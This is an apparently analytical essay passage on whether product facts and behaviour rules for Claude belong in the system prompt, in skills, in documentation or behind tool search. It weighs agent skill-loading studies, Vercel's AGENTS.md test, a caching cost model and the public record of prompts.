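Such failures can have little effect on pass rates. On a smaller set of tasks, the share of needed skills that Claude Opus 4.6 opened fell from 81 to 31 percent, but its pass rate fell only from 65 to 62 percent. A capable agent can often work out a procedure for itself, but it can't work out the price of a subscription, so a model that fails to look up a product fact is more likely to get the answer wrong.

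These studies tested models that are no longer the newest. *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) also warns that scores from different papers aren't directly comparable, because SkillsBench has changed its tasks over time. Two groups have announced tests with newer models. In *Skill Roulette*, Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan 20,400 trials with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol to find out how descriptions, competing skills and task wording affect whether agents open a skill. *SkillBuffBench* (2026) will compare hand-picked skills with ones that agents choose from an installed library.

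### Vercel's always-loaded index

Vercel is a web-hosting company that makes Next.js, a framework for building websites. In January 2026 it tested whether a coding agent did better with a skill or with an index that is always in the context. The agent had to use Next.js features that were too new to be in its training data. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* gives these results:

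| What the agent had | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| No documentation | 53% |
| Documentation in a skill | 53% |
| The same skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| An index of the documentation in AGENTS.md | 100% |

The agent never opened the skill in 56 percent of cases. With an instruction in AGENTS.md, it opened the skill in more than 95 percent of cases, but the wording mattered. In one test, the agent missed a necessary change to the project's configuration when told to open the skill before anything else, but made the change when told to explore the project first.

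Vercel's index contained only the names and locations of files, and the agent still had to open the files it needed, so these results are not evidence that the documentation itself belongs in the prompt. The index took up 8 kilobytes, or roughly 2,000 tokens, about 20 times as much as a typical skill description. It also came with an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model had learned in training. Vercel therefore found that a long, strongly worded pointer to the documentation worked better than a short one.

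The test was also small. Vercel didn't give the number of tasks, but every pass rate it published fits a total of 19. If there were 19, the index passed nine more tasks than the plain skill, which is convincing, but only four more than the skill with an instruction, which could be chance. Vercel had expected skills to win, so it probably didn't design the test to favour the index.

### When moving text saves money

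Lower cost is a common argument for moving text out of the prompt, but a weak one when the block of text is short. Suppose a skill description of *d* tokens replaces a block of *T* tokens. If a share *p* of conversations need the block, and the model fails to open the skill in a share *m* of those, then it opens the skill in a share *p* × (1 − *m*) of all conversations.

The move saves money in one-message conversations if

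*a* × (*T* − *d*) > *p* × (1 − *m*) × (*b* × *T* + *h*)

where *a* is the price per token of text in the prompt, *b* is the price per token of text that the model loads later, and *h* is the cost of the extra call. The extra call is necessary because the model first asks for the file and then has to read the conversation again with the file added.

The product information in the Claude Opus 5 prompt is about 725 words, or roughly 1,300 tokens. A skill description takes about 100 tokens. Anthropic's *Build frontier agents on the Claude Platform* lists Opus 5.5 prices per million tokens as $4 for ordinary input, $5 to write to the cache, $0.20 to read from it, and $20 for output. Suppose the rest of the context is 20,000 tokens and the model writes 100 tokens to open the skill file.

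| One-message conversation | Without caching | With caching |
|---|---|---|
| Block in the prompt | 0.52 cents | 0.026 cents |
| Description in the prompt | 0.04 cents | 0.002 cents |
| Saving if the model doesn't open the skill | 0.48 cents | 0.024 cents |
| Loading the block from the skill | 0.52 cents | 0.65 cents |
| Extra call | 8.2 cents | 0.6 cents |
| The move saves money if the model opens the skill in fewer than | 5.5% of conversations | 1.9% of conversations |
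| Context window taken up by the block in the prompt | 1,300 tokens | 1,300 tokens |

Without caching, moving information from the system prompt to a skill saves money unless the model opens the skill in more than 5.5 percent of conversations. Leaving out the extra call would put that limit at 92 percent. Caching lowers the limit, but longer conversations raise it because the app sends the prompt again with every message. With ten messages and caching, the limit is about 16 percent.

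Caching lowers the cost of the block by 95 percent but frees no space in the context window, as the last row shows. Moving the block into a skill frees 1,200 tokens, about 0.1 percent of a million-token window, in conversations where the model doesn't open the skill. When the model does open it, the block takes up slightly more space than before.

Large tool libraries, by contrast, are cheaper to load on demand. The 72,000 tokens of definitions in Anthropic's example would cost 1.4 cents per message even from the cache, and would fill more than a third of a 200,000-token window. Tool search replaces them with a 500-token tool and loads about 3,000 tokens when needed, which costs about 2.1 cents including the extra call. It is therefore cheaper by the second message, even if every conversation needs a tool. Tool search saves money because it loads only a small part of the library, whereas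 a model that opens a product skill loads the whole block.

These are prices for outside developers. Anthropic's own costs for running the chat app may differ.

### Adding the cost of wrong answers

Perversely, the bill in this inequality gets smaller as *m* gets larger. A model that never opened the skill would save the most money, so a vendor that looked only at its bill would count the model's failures to open the skill as savings.

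To correct this, the vendor has to subtract the expected loss from failures. Failures occur in a share *p* × *m* of conversations, so if each causes an average loss of *L*, the expected loss per conversation is *p* × *m* × *L*. Some failures do no harm, because the model happens to know the answer or admits that it doesn't.

Suppose 1 percent of conversations need the block and the model fails to open the skill in 30 percent of those, a lower rate than in several of the tests above. Over a million one-message conversations with caching, the shorter prompt saves $240. The model opens the skill 7,000 times, which costs about $88 and reduces the saving to about $152. It fails to open the skill the other 3,000 times. Moving the block to a skill is therefore worthwhile only if a failure costs less than about 5 cents on average. That limit rises to about 77 cents with ten-message conversations,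 or to about 24 cents with one-message conversations and a failure rate of only 5 percent.

A single email to customer support probably costs more than any of these amounts, and a wrong statement about a refund could cost far more. Saving money is therefore a poor reason to move a short block of product facts, but a vendor may have other reasons, such as keeping the facts up to date.

### The product-self-knowledge skill

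For product questions, a skill called `product-self-knowledge` serves roughly the same purpose as the product information in Claude's prompt. Its description calls it an authoritative reference for Anthropic's products. Two third-party sites host copies (Playbooks, *product-self-knowledge skill*; Tessl, *product-self-knowledge*), and neither names Anthropic as the author. Anthropic's list of pre-built skills includes only those for making Excel, Word, PowerPoint and PDF files. An early listing of the chat app's skills folder has the same four (Willison, *simonw/claude-skills*).

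Anthropic may still have written it. The copies come from unrelated projects but have nearly identical instructions, so they probably share a source. The text also suits a Claude model that has to answer questions about itself. But no official source confirms who wrote it or whether it runs in the chat app.

The skill is about 2 kilobytes long, or roughly 500 tokens, and contains almost no product facts. It tells the model to work out which product the question is about, find the right page in Anthropic's documentation or help centre, check the details there, and include a link in the answer.

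The two copies differ mainly in their descriptions. The Playbooks description is 31 words long and says to use the skill when users ask about features, prices or limits. Tessl's is about 100 words and begins "Stop and consult this skill". It also covers less obvious cases, such as writing code that uses Anthropic's software or comparing AI companies. Someone may have lengthened it because models weren't opening the skill, though there is no record of the reason.

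The skill and the chat prompt suit different questions. If a user asks what a subscription costs, the published Opus 5 prompt only has Claude refer them to the support site. With the skill and web access, Claude could find the price, but only after opening the skill and then at least one web page. Without web access, it could only offer a link, as it does now.

The system prompt is a better place than a skill for information about newer Claude models. The prompt is already in the context when a user asks whether there is one, whereas a model that relied on a skill would first have to detect that its training data was out of date.

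Moving the product information into a skill would also leave some users out, because skills are available only on paid plans and only with code execution switched on. Free users, who have good reason to ask what the paid plans include, would get no benefit.

Links can also go out of date. The two copies give different addresses for Claude Code's documentation, and Anthropic now hosts it at a third. The old addresses may still redirect, but even a skill made up of links needs maintenance.

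Anthropic includes a comparable skill, `claude-api`, in Claude Code. The *Skills Catalog* from Camunda, a software company, describes a skill of that name from Anthropic's collection as covering model names and prices, among other things. A skill suits these facts better in a coding tool than in a chat app, because a programmer who is using Anthropic's software gives the model an obvious reason to open the skill, and a wrong model name causes an error right away.

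### What belongs where

To decide where a piece of text should go, it helps to ask how often conversations need it, how fast it changes, how bad it would be if the model missed it, and whether the model would look it up when needed. The table's entries are estimates because vendors don't publish how often users ask about these topics.

| Content | Needed | Changes | If the model misses it | Would it look? | Best place |
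|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own name | sometimes | never | confident wrong answer | no | prompt |
| The newest models | sometimes | at every launch | outdated answer | no | prompt, with a date |
| Names of the vendor's other apps | sometimes | every few months | user never hears of a useful app | no | prompt |
| Rules on self-harm | rarely | slowly | serious harm | not reliably | prompt |
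| Prices and message limits | sometimes | often | user may lose money | yes, if the prompt has a link | documentation |
| Model names for developers | rarely in chat | at every launch | code fails visibly | usually | skill |
| How to make a spreadsheet | sometimes | slowly | poor file | yes | skill |
| Definitions of specialised tools | rarely | slowly | model says it can't help | with a hint | tool search |

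Flavio recommends keeping rules that apply to every task in the main prompt, putting special procedures in skills, and storing fast-changing facts such as model names in one place that tools can read. This works for many facts, but not for those the model wouldn't look up. A model whose training data ends in May can use that data to answer which Claude is newest, and nothing in the question indicates that the answer is out of date. As described in the previous section, Claude Opus 5.5 failed to search before recommending brands, which suggests that newer models have this problem too.

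The system prompt often needs only a few words about a product. If it names Claude in Excel, the model can tell a user that the add-in exists and then look up how to install it. Without the name, the model may say that it can't work inside a spreadsheet. The names of the apps should therefore stay in the prompt, but the details can go in a skill or a tool.

Text that changes often doesn't always have to move out of the system prompt. The app's software already fills in the date at the start of each chat, and it could insert a shared list of models in the same way. Anthropic would then need to update only that list, as it would with a shared skill, instead of updating each model's prompt separately. Every model would have current facts without opening a skill, and the vendor would lose the cached copy of the text below the list only when the list changed.

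Moving text out of the system prompt can also change when it applies. When Anthropic moved the code review and verification instructions from Claude Code's prompt into skills, it said that Claude could call them selectively. In a later version, the skills `verify` and `code-review` run only when the user asks for them because, according to Anthropic, these checks take time and use many tokens, and users should control when that happens. This is sensible for programmers, who know they can ask for a review, but instructions for responding to someone in crisis can't depend on the user asking for them.

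### What leaves the public record

Anthropic's archive contains the core prompts but not the skills. If Anthropic moved the product information in the Opus 5 prompt into an unpublished skill, the public text would lose about 725 words. Readers comparing versions would see the deletion but couldn't tell whether Anthropic had dropped the information, moved it or rewritten it.

The public loses very little when prices or setup instructions move from the system prompt to a documentation page, because anyone can read the page. Moving rules about behaviour to an unpublished skill or tool matters more, because users would have to rely on extracted copies, as they already do for the unpublished parts of the prompt.

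Skills may be easier to extract accurately than prompts, because a skill is a file and a model that can run code may be able to copy it exactly instead of reciting it. According to Willison, Claude readily listed its skills when the developer Jesse Vincent asked about them. But an outsider has to know that a skill exists to extract it, and a vendor can change the file without announcing it.

Anthropic could avoid the problem by adding the chat app's skills to its archive, with dates, as it does for prompts. It already shares some skills, including `claude-api`, in a public collection. Skills multiply easily, and Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* (2026) says that the company has hundreds in active use internally. Publishing only the ones that Anthropic gives to its users would limit the amount of text and still give outsiders what they need. Because skills are ordinary files,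 software could publish each new version when it goes live. That would prevent a mismatch like the one between xAI's public repository and the instructions Grok was actually running.
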